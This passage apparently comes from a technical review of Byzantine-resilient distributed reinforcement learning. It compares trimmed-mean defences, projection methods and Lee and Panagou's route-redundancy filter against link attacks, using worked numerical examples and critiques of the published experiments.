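Gupta and Vaidya determine when exact answers are possible for convex, differentiable costs. Their condition, called 2t-redundancy for t faulty agents, is that every group of n − 2t agents has the same best solution. If each agent's cost is the squared distance from its private fixed point, this condition requires all the fixed points to coincide. This also follows directly, because if two agents have different fixed points, leaving out one gives a different average from leaving out the other. In a table with one entry per state, exactness therefore requires the expected reward in each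 state to be the same for all agents, who then need one another only to reduce noise.

*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that redundancy holds trivially when all agents draw their data from the same distribution. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) requires only an answer within a distance ε of the exact one when noise makes the agents' solutions differ slightly. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), a correspondingly relaxed form of redundancy is necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to achieve this accuracy.

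For non-negative costs without redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee. An algorithm can find an answer at which all but t of the honest agents have a combined cost no greater than the lowest total cost for all honest agents. This permits a wide range of answers. With honest private values of 10, 20 and 30, squared costs and t = 1, any answer from about 6.3 to 33.7 qualifies, although the correct answer is 20.

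A designer can also choose a target that does not depend on which agents are Byzantine. Suppose twelve fully connected agents observe the four rewards of the example, three agents to each reward, and everyone knows which agents observe the same reward. If one agent is Byzantine, the honest agents' average value still depends on which agent it is, ranging from 23.6 to 26.4. But the average of the four rewards is 2.5 in every case. The honest agents can recover it by taking the majority report for each reward, provided a broadcast protocol ensures that they all see the same reports.

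Both theorems concern the value of a fixed policy, but later papers sometimes cite them as proving more than that. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) accurately describe the result as showing that it is generally impossible to evaluate the honest agents' average reward exactly. In their paper on actor-critic learning, they describe it as showing that it is generally impossible to learn optimal policies. This does not follow directly, because agents can often identify the best action without exact values.

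The same argument proves the broader claim that, in the worst case, honest agents cannot identify the action that is best for them on average. Suppose agent 2 must choose between action X, which gives the four agents rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and action Y, which gives each of them 2.5. If agent 4 is Byzantine, the honest agents average 2 under X, so Y is better. If agent 1 is Byzantine, they average 3 under X, so X is better. Agent 2 sees the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which action to choose. If Y gave everyone 5, it would be best whichever agent was Byzantine, and agent 2 could choose correctly without knowing the exact values.

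The impossibility theorems may also not apply to weaker faults. In a link attack, an attacker alters messages in transit, but every agent remains honest. All four rewards then belong in the average, so the correct value is 25 whichever links the attacker controls. Lee and Panagou use this to recover the exact fault-free result on networks that carry enough redundant copies of each message.

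## How much does discarding extreme messages achieve?

Most defences for networked agents replace the plain average in the consensus step with a trimmed mean. In a fully connected group of n agents, each honest agent takes these steps for every parameter separately:

1. It collects n values, its own and one from each neighbour.
2. It sorts them.
3. It discards the f largest and the f smallest.
4. It averages the n − 2f values that remain.

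Suppose agent 4 in the four-agent example is Byzantine, so the honest rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and the correct value is 20. With step size 1 and all estimates starting at zero, the honest messages in round 1 are 1, 2 and 3. If agent 4 sends 100, the honest agents discard 100 and 1 and average 2 and 3 to get 2.5. If it sends −100, they discard −100 and 3 and average 1 and 2 to get 1.5.

Agent 4 can also send a number that survives the trimming, such as 2.6. The honest agents then discard 1 and 3 and average 2 and 2.6, which gives 2.3. A false value that survives always lies between two honest ones. At most f values are false, so if one survives, at most f − 1 of the discarded values are false. At least one of the f largest values and at least one of the f smallest must therefore be honest.

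Wu and colleagues use this fact to remove the Byzantine agents from the equations. Any number between two others is a weighted average of them, and here 2.6 = 0.2·1 + 0.8·3. The result of 2.3 is therefore 0.1·1 + 0.5·2 + 0.4·3, a weighted average of honest messages alone. The attacker can no longer introduce a value outside the honest range, but it can still influence the weights.

### What the attacker can still force

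The honest agents' messages have the same order as their rewards, so when agent 4 sends a very high number in every round, the honest agents all average the messages of agents 2 and 3. The shared estimate then changes as w ← w + α(2.5 − 0.1w) and settles at 25. When agent 4 always sends a very low number, the estimate settles at 15.

No other attack can push the limit outside the range from 15 to 25, even if agent 4 sends different values to different agents. Raising one message never lowers a trimmed mean, and higher estimates in one round lead to higher estimates in the next. Agent 4 therefore produces the highest estimates it can by sending everyone the largest possible number in every round.

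Trimming is as good as possible for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, because its worst error, 5, equals the unavoidable error. Agent 4 can cause this error without sending a false message. If it earns 4 and follows the algorithm, the honest agents discard its message and agent 1's, and arrive at 25.

When agent 4 sends high values, every agent discards agent 1's message, but agent 1 still uses the messages of agents 2 and 3. Agent 1's reward then has no effect on the result. In the matrix of weights among the honest agents, agent 1's column sums to 0 and the other two columns each sum to 1.5, so the consensus step no longer preserves the honest average. In their 2026 paper on Q-learning, Lee and Panagou explain more generally that such defences miss the exact optimum because discarding extreme values can turn a two-way link into a one-way link, which biases the update.

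### Byrd-TD and its error floor

Wu and colleagues call their algorithm Byrd-TD(λ). Each honest agent i trims only the messages it receives and always keeps its own parameters. For each parameter, the update is

wᵢ ← (wᵢ + Σ surviving wⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Bᵢ − 2qᵢ + 1) + α × (local TD increment).

Here Nᵢ and Bᵢ are the numbers of honest and Byzantine neighbours, and qᵢ is the trimming number, so the denominator is the number of values the agent averages. The agent knows the sum Nᵢ + Bᵢ but not Nᵢ or Bᵢ separately. The local increment multiplies the TD error by a decaying sum of recent feature vectors. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly this sum decays, and λ = 0 leaves only the latest vector, which gives TD(0).

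The guarantee requires Bᵢ ≤ qᵢ < Nᵢ/3 at every honest agent, a sufficiently connected network and step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/k. Let h be an upper bound on the reward heterogeneity among the honest agents. Wu and colleagues prove that the squared disagreement among the honest agents falls in proportion to α². With a suitable step-size constant, the squared distance from the correct parameters falls roughly as ln k/k towards a floor proportional to

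D h / (1 − γλ)², where D = N / min(Nᵢ + Bᵢ − 2qᵢ + 1) − 1.

N is the number of honest agents, and the minimum is taken over them. Wu and colleagues call D the degree of network unsaturation. In a complete network of 8 honest and 2 Byzantine agents with q = 2, each honest agent has 7 honest neighbours and averages 7 + 2 − 4 + 1 = 6 values, so D = 8/6 − 1 = 1/3. The condition on q holds narrowly, since 2 is less than 7/3.

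D measures how unequal the attacker can make the honest agents' influence. If the 8 honest agents had equal influence, each would have a weight of 1/8, but an agent that averages six values can give one honest agent a weight of 1/6, which is a third more. Wu and colleagues prove that no honest agent's long-run weight exceeds 1/6.

A short calculation shows why the floor contains the product D h. Let pᵢ be the long-run weight of honest agent i and r̄ the honest average reward. The error in the reward that the group effectively learns from is Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)(rᵢ − r̄). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most N h · Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)². Because the weights sum to one, Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)² = Σ pᵢ² − 1/N. This is at most the largest weight minus 1/N, which is at most D/N, so the squared error is at most D h.

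Suppose the 8 honest agents earn 1 to 8, so their average is 4.5 and h = 5.25. The bound allows an error of √(5.25/3), or about 1.32. In the worst attack, both Byzantine agents send very large numbers, the rewards of 1 and 2 lose their influence, and the effective reward is the average of 3 to 8, which is 5.5. The error is therefore 1 in the reward and 10 in the value when γ = 0.9.

Adding honest agents helps only if they are well connected. With 98 honest and 2 Byzantine agents in a complete network, D is about 0.02. But if 100 honest agents each have only four honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, D is 24, and the bound is too loose to be of much use.

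Choosing λ also involves a trade-off. When γ = 0.9, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the limit on TD learning's own approximation error from 10 times the smallest achievable error to that error. But it multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γλ)² in the attack term by 100. Wu and colleagues recommend a small λ when rewards differ widely or the network is sparse.

Wu and colleagues assume only that the variation in rewards across agents is bounded, and the bound h appears in their error floor. Identical rewards are the special case h = 0, in which the floor disappears. When rewards differ, the theorem guarantees only an approximate answer, so it does not conflict with the impossibility of learning the exact honest average. Hairi and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that this analysis implicitly assumes identical rewards for all agents. *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (Xie, Mou and Sundaram,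 2021) describes the assumption correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task in which each agent was rewarded based on its distance from its own target. In a complete network of 7 honest and 2 Byzantine agents, the Byzantine agents sent the negatives of their true parameters. Plain averaging failed, while trimming with q = 2 still worked. The theorem does not quite cover this network, because it requires q to be less than 6/3 = 2. In random networks, trimming also withstood attackers that sent only zeros or noisy copies of an honest agent's parameters.

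### Agreement is not accuracy

Hairi and colleagues' BDTD algorithm uses the trimmed mean in a fully connected network with n ≥ 3f + 1. When trimming, an agent may discard its own parameter as well as those it receives. It then adds its local TD increment to the trimmed mean, with step sizes that shrink towards zero. They prove that the distance between each honest agent's estimate and the honest agents' average tends to zero, even when Byzantine agents send different values to different recipients.

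The theorem does not establish that the shared estimate converges, or how close it comes to the correct value. In the example, agent 4 can send high values until the shared estimate rises to 22, then low values until it falls to 18, and repeat this forever. The honest agents agree with one another throughout. With step size 10/k, the round number grows by a factor of 7/3 during each swing. With step size 1/k, it grows by a factor of about 4,800, so for long periods the estimate would appear to have settled.

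The proof also assumes a single feature, so the estimated value of state s is φ(s)w, where w is the only number the agents learn. If the feature is twice as large in one state as in another, the estimated value will be too, whatever rewards the agents observe.

If every agent reaches the correct parameters, they all agree, but agents can also agree on wrong ones. Agreement alone is easy to achieve, since agents that ignore all their data and set every parameter to zero agree perfectly. The agents' average can also be correct when they disagree. For example, three honest agents that learn alone could hold values of 10, 20 and 30 when the correct value is 20.

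Agreement still matters in actor-critic learning, because the agents are supposed to improve their policies using the same evaluation. But if that evaluation is wrong, they may all improve their policies for the wrong objective, as they do when a single adversary attacks plain averaging.

### Medians, medoids and a test with ten agents

Agents can combine messages robustly in other ways. Hairi and colleagues compared BDTD with plain averaging and four alternatives:

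- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter.
- Krum selects one whole parameter vector, the one with the smallest total distance to a set of its neighbours. Such a central member of a set is called a medoid.
- FLTrust ignores vectors that point away from the agent's own, rescales the rest to the length of its own vector and averages them.
- SCCLIP limits how far each received vector can lie from the agent's own before averaging.

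Agents can use a median without knowing f, but it uses less of the information from honest agents. Suppose there are two Byzantine agents and eight honest ones, and that five of the honest agents earn 0 and three earn 4, so the correct value is 15. With the trimmed mean, the attackers can force any value from about 6.7 to 20. With the median, they can force it down to 0, because the two middle values can both come from agents that earn 0. In the four-agent example, the two rules give the same result, since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two.

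A medoid keeps one agent's parameters together, but the result then reflects only that agent. If every agent in the example selected agent 3's message in each round, the honest agents would agree on 30.

The experiment used ten agents, two of them malicious, on a navigation task called Simple Spread. All agents followed a uniformly random policy, and the value estimate had 40 features. Besides the random Gaussian attack and the crafted Trim attack, the attackers used a Krum attack, designed to mislead Krum. Hairi and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and measured two errors:

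- The Bellman error is the squared gap between an agent's estimate for a state and the honest average reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They averaged it over honest agents and time steps.
- The consensus error is the mean squared distance of the honest agents' parameters from their average.

The consensus error can be zero when the Bellman error is not. If agent 4 pushes the agents' shared value to 25 in the four-agent example, the consensus error is 0 but the Bellman error is (2 + 22.5 − 25)² = 0.25.

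BDTD performed best overall. Under the Trim attack, its Bellman error was comparable to that of plain averaging without any attack. Krum had a small consensus error but a large Bellman error under all three attacks, a result Hairi and colleagues describe as a "poor consensus". Under the Krum attack, FLTrust had a low Bellman error but a substantial consensus error. Under the Gaussian attack, FLTrust's final Bellman error was 0.801.

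These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem, because its proof requires one feature and shrinking step sizes, while the experiment used 40 features and a step size of 0.1. The theorem of Wu and colleagues comes closer to covering the experiment. It allows many features, and a network of 8 honest and 2 Byzantine agents meets its condition on q, but it also requires shrinking step sizes.

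The task may also be too easy, because trimming does the most harm when honest agents' rewards differ widely, and this experiment hardly tests that case. Hairi and colleagues describe a reward that depends on how close the nearest agent is to each landmark, with a penalty for collisions. The landmark term is the same for every agent, so their rewards may differ only through collisions.

### Why several features cause trouble

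Figura and colleagues' paper on resilient actor-critic learning shows that trimming each parameter separately can produce an estimate outside the range of the honest agents' estimates. Their example has two states, s = 0 and s = 1, and three honest agents with rewards i − 4s for i = 1, 2 and 3. The agents estimate the average reward as a + bs, which can represent the correct answer, 2 − 4s, exactly. A fourth agent always sends a = 5 and b = −10. Estimating a reward is the same as TD learning with γ = 0, so the problem also affects value estimates.

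If both states are equally likely, the average updates show where the estimates settle. An observation in state 0 changes only a, and one in state 1 changes a and b by the same amount.

- For a, the false value is too high, so the agents discard it together with agent 1's value. The parameter a therefore moves as if the reward were the average for agents 2 and 3, which is 2.5 in state 0 and −1.5 in state 1.
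- For b, the false value is too low, so the agents discard it together with agent 3's value. The parameter b moves as if the reward in state 1 were the average for agents 1 and 2, which is −2.5.

The parameter b stops moving when a + b = −2.5. Observations in state 1 then still push a upwards, with an error of −1.5 + 2.5 = 1. Observations in state 0 cancel this push only when a is 1 above 2.5, so a = 3.5 and b = −6. The estimate for state 0 is therefore 3.5, although no honest agent earns more than 3 there. No weighted average of the honest rewards gives this result, so trimming misses even the relaxed target that Hairi and colleagues propose. With a table of one parameter per state, the attacker could shift each estimate by only 0.5.

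Figura and colleagues respond by trimming a single number per message instead of every parameter. A local TD step changes an agent's parameters only in the direction of the current feature vector φ, which all agents know. Agent i can therefore estimate the TD error that neighbour j used by projecting the neighbour's message onto that direction:

εᵢⱼ = φᵀ(w̃ⱼ − wᵢ) / (α‖φ‖²).

This number equals the neighbour's TD error if the neighbour is honest and the two agents held the same parameters before the step. Agent i sorts the numbers for all its neighbours, discards up to H that are larger than its own and up to H that are smaller, and averages the rest. It uses the average as its own TD error. A Byzantine neighbour may still send any vector, but only one number derived from that vector affects the update, so the attacker can no longer push a up and b down at the same time.

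| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rewards | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 |
| Correct average | 2 | −2 |
| Trimming each parameter | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Projecting, then discarding the highest and lowest number | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The last row simplifies the method slightly by letting agents discard their own number. In Figura and colleagues' simulation of the same example, their full method avoided the overestimate.

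Agents could instead aggregate whole vectors so that the result is always a weighted average of honest vectors. Figura and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Vaidya that the number of reliable machines needed for this grows with the number of Byzantine machines times the number of parameters. With 2 attackers and 40 features, that product is 80, far more than the 8 honest agents in Hairi and colleagues' experiment.

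The projection method followed a 2020 actor-critic algorithm by Lin and others. As Figura and colleagues describe that algorithm, every agent sends its parameters to a central coordinator, which returns the trimmed mean of each parameter. All agents receive the same result, so they agree automatically, and a faulty agent can't send different values to different agents. However, the agents must trust the coordinator, and trimming each parameter separately can still produce the error above.

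Figura and colleagues prove that, under their method, the honest agents reach agreement and their estimates stay within a bounded region around the correct parameters for the honest agents' average reward. The honest agents' policies approach a neighbourhood of a local optimum, provided that the Byzantine agents' policies converge. The bounded region grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards and shrinks to a single point if those rewards are equal.

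The experiments used a version with neural networks, which the theorems do not cover, and five agents on a six-by-six grid. This version trims each parameter in the hidden layers and uses projection only in the output layer. One adversarial agent either learned only from its own reward, sent constant parameters, or trained the shared estimates to lower the others' rewards. Without trimming, the other four agents performed poorly in all three cases. With trimming at H = 1, they learned near-optimal policies. When no agent was adversarial, trimming made almost no difference. The results are averages over five runs of a single task.

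### Networks that survive trimming

In a sparse network, trimming can cut honest agents off from one another. Suppose ten agents, all honest, form two groups of five. Each agent has links to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. Agents in the first group earn 1, and those in the second earn 3. If every agent discards the largest and smallest values it receives, it discards the only value from the other group. The groups' value estimates then settle at 10 and 30 instead of 20.

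A (2H+1)-robust graph prevents this. In any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent has 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. It discards at most 2H values, so it always keeps at least one from outside. In the example with H = 1, some agent would need three neighbours outside its group, but each has only one. Figura and colleagues rely on a lemma by LeBlanc and others (2013) that removing up to k incoming values at each agent lowers a graph's robustness by at most k. The network is therefore still 1-robust after trimming, which is enough for information to spread.

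The paper's abstract allows H Byzantine agents in each honest agent's neighbourhood, but the formal assumption behind its theorems allows only H in the whole network.

Checking whether a network is robust enough is hard because the definition covers every pair of disjoint groups of agents. Each agent can be in the first group, the second or neither, which gives (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents have 28,501 such pairs, and fifty have about 3.6 × 10²³. Lee and Panagou cite a proof that the problem is co-NP-complete. Someone who finds two badly connected groups can quickly show that a network is not robust, but no known method efficiently confirms robustness for every network.

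The condition can be much easier to check for particular networks. In a fully connected network of n agents, the smaller of any two disjoint groups has at most n/2 members, so each member has at least n/2 neighbours outside that group. With five agents, each member therefore has at least three such neighbours, the number required when H = 1. A designer can start from a structure known to be robust, but agents whose links change as they move may be unable to verify the condition.

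### Trimming in Q-learning

Xie and colleagues discard extreme messages in Q-learning. A central controller chooses the actions, so Byzantine agents can affect only the learning. The algorithm allows up to F Byzantine agents among each honest agent's neighbours and requires a (2F+1)-robust network. The honest agents' values converge to a neighbourhood of the optimal values for their average reward.

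Trimming makes links one-way and changes them from round to round, so Xie and colleagues first study Q-learning without attackers on such networks. They show that the final error is at most R, the largest difference between any two agents' private optimal values. If three agents' private optimal values are 10, 20 and 30, R is 20. The bound is loose, since trimming in the four-agent example causes an error of at most 5.

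Approximate value estimates can still be enough to choose the right action. If every estimate is within R of the true value, any two actions whose true values differ by more than 2R are still ranked correctly. Similarly, Xie and colleagues state that each honest agent running their resilient algorithm learns the optimal policy if the optimal values of different actions are far enough apart. When the gap between those values is small compared with the differences between private rewards, the guarantee no longer determines which action is best.

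In their two papers from 2026, Lee and Panagou obtain exact answers instead, but only against link attacks.

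## Is the exact answer recoverable when only the links are corrupted?

An attacker who controls a radio channel or a router can alter messages between correctly working agents. Lee and Panagou study such link attacks in two papers from 2026, one on Q-learning (April) and one on actor-critic learning (September). In both, every agent follows the algorithm, observes its true reward and sends correct parameters. The attacker can alter messages in both directions on at most F links, and may pick different links each time. The agents know F but not which links the attacker picked.

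Lamport and colleagues treat a failed communication line as one more traitor. That is safe when generals only have to agree on an order, but in policy evaluation it would make the group leave out an honest agent's reward. If the attacker altered messages between agents 1 and 4 in the four-agent example and the group counted one of those agents as Byzantine, the group would aim for 20 or 30 instead of the correct 25.

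When only the links are corrupted, every agent is honest, so the impossibility of learning the exact honest average does not apply. F must still be limited, because an attacker who could rewrite everything agent 4 sends could hide that agent's true reward from the others.

### Sending every value by several routes

The remedy appears in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), where processors send their own values and relay the values they receive, so that each can work out a value for every other. In the example, suppose agent 4 sends the number 4 and the attacker changes it to 100 on the link to agent 1. Agents 2 and 3 receive the true number and relay it to agent 1, which then has one copy of 100 and two copies of 4 and takes the majority value, 4.

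Lee and Panagou build this exchange into the Q-learning method of Kar and colleagues. The numbers that the agents store and exchange estimate long-run costs, so lower is better. For the current state and action, one learning step runs as follows:

1. Each agent sends its number, labelled with its own name, to its neighbours.
2. Each agent relays all the labelled numbers it has received to its neighbours.
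3. For every other agent k, agent i gathers the copies labelled k, including any that came directly.
4. If at least 3F + 1 copies agree, agent i accepts that number. Otherwise it ignores agent k in this step.
5. Agent i moves its own number towards the accepted ones and adds a local Q-learning update based on its private cost.

The threshold comes from counting the false copies that can reach agent i. The attacker can alter F links in each of the two communication rounds. In the first round, an altered link can deliver a false number labelled k to the agents at both of its ends, so up to 2F agents may hold one. All of these agents may be neighbours of agent i and relay the false numbers to it. In the second round, the attacker can alter F more of the relayed copies. Agent i therefore receives at most 3F false copies, one fewer than it needs to accept a number.

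The number of true copies must also reach the threshold of 3F + 1. Suppose there are c routes from agent k to agent i, each either a direct link or a path through one common neighbour. Up to 2F copies may be corrupted in the first round and F in the second, so at least c − 3F true copies arrive. This meets the threshold whenever c is at least 6F + 1. With F = 1, two agents need at least seven routes between them.

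The count of 2F is conservative. In the first round each agent sends only its own number, so a receiver that can identify the link a message arrived on can reject a message from agent 2 that is labelled as agent 4's. Then only agent k's own links matter in that round, so at most 2F false copies reach agent i and 4F + 1 routes are enough.

### Networks with enough routes

To describe a suitable network, Lee and Panagou count the routes between every pair of agents: the number of common neighbours, plus one if the two are linked. They then draw a second graph, the r-2-hop graph, which joins two agents if they have at least r routes between them. A network is (r, r′)-redundant, where r > r′ ≥ 0, if

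- its r-2-hop graph is connected, and
- any two agents that this graph does not join have at most r′ routes between them.

The Q-learning algorithm needs a (6F + 1, 0)-redundant network, which means any two agents must have either at least 6F + 1 routes between them or none.

The second condition rules out pairs with a single route because the attacker can insert extra copies of a true number. With F = 1 and a single route, agent i normally receives one copy of agent k's number and ignores it. If the attacker adds three more correct copies, agent i reaches the threshold of four and accepts the number, while agent k still ignores agent i's. Every number in use is correct, but information now flows in only one direction. If there is no route, the three inserted copies fall short of the threshold.

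Lee and Panagou give a simple way to build such a network. Choose r agents as a core, link them all to one another, and link every other agent to each of them. Any two agents outside the core have the r core agents as common neighbours. An outside agent and a core agent have a direct link and r − 1 routes through the rest of the core. For ten agents and F = 1, the core has seven members and the network uses 42 of the 45 possible links, which is close to full connection. With 100 agents and the same core size, it uses only 672 of 4,950.

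Checking a given network is also easy. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of A² count common neighbours, so each entry of A² + A outside the diagonal is the number of routes between two agents. Ordinary matrix multiplication takes about n³ steps for n agents. Comparing each entry with r and r′ and checking that the r-2-hop graph is connected takes less time. For fifty agents, n³ is only 125,000, whereas the definition of r-robustness involves far too many pairs of groups to check one by one.

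Unlike r-robustness, redundancy can disappear when a network gains a link. Suppose 28 agents are arranged in four rows of seven, each linked to everyone in its own row and the adjacent rows. This network is (7, 0)-redundant because agents in the first and last rows have no routes between them and all other pairs have at least seven. Adding one link between the first row and the last creates a pair with exactly one route, so the condition fails. Agents with a fixed, known network could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance whose values to consider, but agents whose links change as they move may not be able to.

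### The actor-critic version

In the September paper, the agents exchange parameter vectors instead of single numbers. Each message contains the sender's estimates of the values and the team reward. Receivers compare whole messages, so an attacker cannot manipulate the parameters one by one, as it can under trimming. As before, the agents send messages, relay them and count the copies they receive. Each agent relays only messages it received directly from the original sender, and a receiver counts at most one copy from each relaying neighbour.

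Lee and Panagou also redefine F as the maximum number of links the attacker can alter in a whole time step, rather than in each communication round. Each altered link can then add or remove at most one copy of agent k's message at agent i. If c routes connect the two agents, the number of true copies that arrive lies between c − F and c + F.

The agents accept a message if at least r − F copies agree. This choice gives the network condition directly:

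- If c ≥ r, at least r − F true copies always arrive, and both agents accept each other.
- If c ≤ r − 2F − 1, at most r − F − 1 copies arrive even with the attacker's additions, and neither accepts the other.
- At most F copies of a false message can arrive, which is fewer than r − F as long as r > 2F.

The network must therefore be (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant for some r above 2F. With F = 1, for example, r = 3 rules out pairs with one or two routes, while r = 5 allows those pairs but rules out pairs with three or four. The smallest choice, r = 2F + 1, matches a result that Lamport and colleagues proved for traitorous generals. If at most k generals are traitors, a majority vote recovers a loyal general's message when it travels by 2k + 1 routes that share no intermediary.

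| | Q-learning, April 2026 | Actor-critic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| F limits the altered links in each | Communication round | Time step |
| Matching copies needed | 3F + 1 | r − F, with r > 2F |
| Network condition | (6F + 1, 0)-redundant | (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant |
| Smallest fully connected group for F = 1 | 8 agents | 4 agents |
| Links in the core construction, 10 agents, F = 1 | 42 | 24 |

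Part of the improvement comes from assuming a weaker attacker. In the four-agent example, suppose the attacker replaces agent 4's message to agent 1 with 100 in the first round, then does the same to the copy that agent 3 relays in the second. Agent 1 receives 100 directly, 4 from agent 2 and 100 from agent 3, so it accepts 100. Under the Q-learning paper's definition, this attack would have F = 1, because only one link is altered in each round. The actor-critic paper's definition gives F = 2, which requires five routes, and four agents can have only three.

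### Why acceptance has to be mutual

Recovering the exact answer requires removing false messages and using a consensus step that gives every agent the same total influence. The second condition fails when agent A uses agent B's message but B does not use A's.

In the Q-learning update, agent i adds −β(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) for each agent j it accepts, where β is a small step size and Qᵢ is agent i's current number. If agent j also accepts agent i, it adds −β(Qⱼ − Qᵢ). The two terms cancel in the group sum, so only the private costs change the group average. The actor-critic version gives weight 1/n to each accepted message and the remaining weight to the agent's own parameters. If acceptance is mutual, the weight matrix is symmetric, so its columns sum to one, as its rows do.

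Suppose agent 4 in the example always ignored agent 1, while agent 1 continued to use agent 4's messages. Agents 1 to 3 would give everyone a weight of 1/4, while agent 4 would give itself 1/2 and agents 2 and 3 1/4 each. The long-run influences of agents 1 to 4 would then be 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3, which makes the effective reward 2.75. With shrinking step sizes, the group would settle on 27.5, even though no agent used a false number. If agent 1 also ignored agent 4, the group would return to 25, because the two could still influence each other through agents 2 and 3.

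Trimming offers no such protection, since each agent decides separately what to discard. With rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 11, trimming gives a value of 20, while the redundancy filter accepts all four agents' messages and gives the correct value of 40.

Once the filter has removed every altered message and acceptance is mutual, the algorithm behaves exactly like the fault-free one on the r-2-hop graph. Lee and Panagou can therefore reuse existing convergence proofs. For Q-learning, all agents' estimates converge with probability one to the optimal values for the average cost, as Kar and colleagues showed for the case without an attacker. For a fixed policy with linear features, every agent's parameters converge to the TD fixed point for the average of all rewards. When the agents also improve their policies, the policies converge to the same kind of local equilibrium as without attacks, which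 may not be the best joint policy.

The actor-critic proof allows the network to change over time, but only if the changes don't depend on the states, actions or estimates. Robots whose radio links depend on their positions would violate this condition, because their actions change their positions. The filter would still remove false messages whenever the network was redundant enough, but the convergence theorem would not apply as stated.

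### Robot pairs and circular formations

In the Q-learning experiment, ten robots had to complete six tasks in order, and a controller assigned two robots to each task. The chance of finishing a task in one step and the robots' private costs both depended on the task and the pair. Lee and Panagou drew the pair's costs at random between 0 and 50, and robots outside the pair had zero cost. The network was the 42-link construction with F = 1. In every communication round, the attacker picked one link at random and inserted the number 10,000.

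Lee and Panagou compared their method with the trimming algorithm of Xie and colleagues, whose requirements the same network also meets. In that algorithm, an agent keeps its own number and discards up to F of the numbers above it and up to F of those below it. Lee and Panagou's agents learned the same policy as in a fault-free run for all six tasks, while the trimming agents chose the wrong pair for tasks 1, 4, 5 and 6.

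The inserted numbers cannot have entered the trimmed averages. Costs of at most 50 and a discount of 0.9 keep honest estimates at or below 500, so 10,000 was always the largest number and the receiver always discarded it. The errors must have come from the true values that the agents lost or discarded. These losses are especially harmful in this task because at least eight of the ten robots have zero cost in a given step, and the few with nonzero costs tend to have the outlying values. The experiment therefore shows the error that trimming causes when agents' private costs differ widely, more than it shows resistance to a clever attack. It also uses only one random set of costs.

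In the September experiment, ten simulated robots learned to form a circle around a landmark. Each could stay still or push in one of four directions, and its reward fell as it got farther from its assigned place on the circle. The attacker altered one or two randomly chosen links of agent 1 by adding a positive amount to every parameter sent over them. Lee and Panagou scaled this amount to the size of the parameters and capped it at 1, so the false messages were much less conspicuous than values of 10,000. They used r = 2F + 1 and reshuffled the agents' places in the network every 20 episodes.

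Each method was trained for 10,000 episodes with five random seeds. With either one or two altered links, the redundancy filter reached the same reward level as training without an attack. Unprotected averaging, per-parameter trimming, and the projection method of Figura and colleagues ended with lower rewards.

The agents used neural networks, which the convergence theorems do not cover. This matters less here than in the experiments on trimming, because the guarantee that the filter removes false messages depends only on the copies of each message and the routes they take, whatever the parameters represent. Since the communication networks met the redundancy condition, the filtered run had to behave like a fault-free run on the r-2-hop graph. The experiment mainly confirms that such a run learns the task.

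### What relaying costs, and whether signatures would do

An agent with d neighbours normally sends one message over each link. With relaying, it sends d + 1 over each link: its own and the d it received. In the ten-agent network with a core of three, the total rises from 48 messages per time step to 354, and the three core agents send 270 of them. For Q-learning, each message is a single number with a label, so the extra traffic may be negligible. In the formation task, each message contains the parameters of a value network and a reward network, and a value network with 60 inputs and 30 hidden units has 1,861 parameters. Relaying also requires two rounds of communication before every update.

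Cryptographic signatures are an obvious alternative because they detect tampering in transit. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, that any change to a signed message is detectable, and that everyone can check who signed it. Under these assumptions, loyal generals who form a connected network can agree, however many traitors there are.

If agents sign their messages, a receiver facing link attacks needs only one intact copy of a message instead of a majority. Two agents then need only F + 1 routes between them, whereas the actor-critic filter needs 2F + 1. The signature must cover the time step, or the attacker could replace a new message with an old one that still has a valid signature.

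Signatures alone would not give the exact average. Suppose agents send signed messages without relaying them, and the attacker keeps damaging what agent 1 sends to agent 4. Agent 4 detects the damage and discards those messages, but agent 1 still uses agent 4's messages. This is the one-way exchange that moves the group from 25 to 27.5. The agents still need a second route, a successful retransmission, or some way to tell agent 1 to ignore agent 4 as well. The same applies if the attacker blocks messages, which signatures cannot prevent.

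The redundancy filter can be more practical than signatures in some systems. Signatures require every agent to have the others' public keys and keep its own private key secret, while the filter needs only comparisons and a trustworthy limit on F. In his note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport calls the paper's signatures a metaphor because they have to withstand only random failures, not an intelligent adversary. A simple checksum might therefore be enough against noise on a line, but agents facing a deliberate attacker need real cryptography or enough independent routes. Lee and Panagou compare their methods with trimming and projection but not with signed messages, so their experiments do not show which approach uses fewer resources.

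### How much "fully" covers

Both papers have "Fully Byzantine-Resilient" in their titles. "Fully" is accurate in the sense that the agents recover the exact fault-free result, not just a neighbourhood of it, however the attacker behaves over time. "Byzantine" is more misleading, because most of this literature uses it to describe agents, and here only the links are corrupted. Lee and Panagou acknowledge in the September paper that this is the weaker kind of attack.

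Choosing a larger F does not make the theorems cover a Byzantine agent that lies to everyone. Such an agent is equivalent to an attacker who controls all of its links. Every route from an agent begins with one of its own links, so an agent needs at least 2F + 1 links to have 2F + 1 routes to anyone. The theorems therefore always assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of any agent's links.

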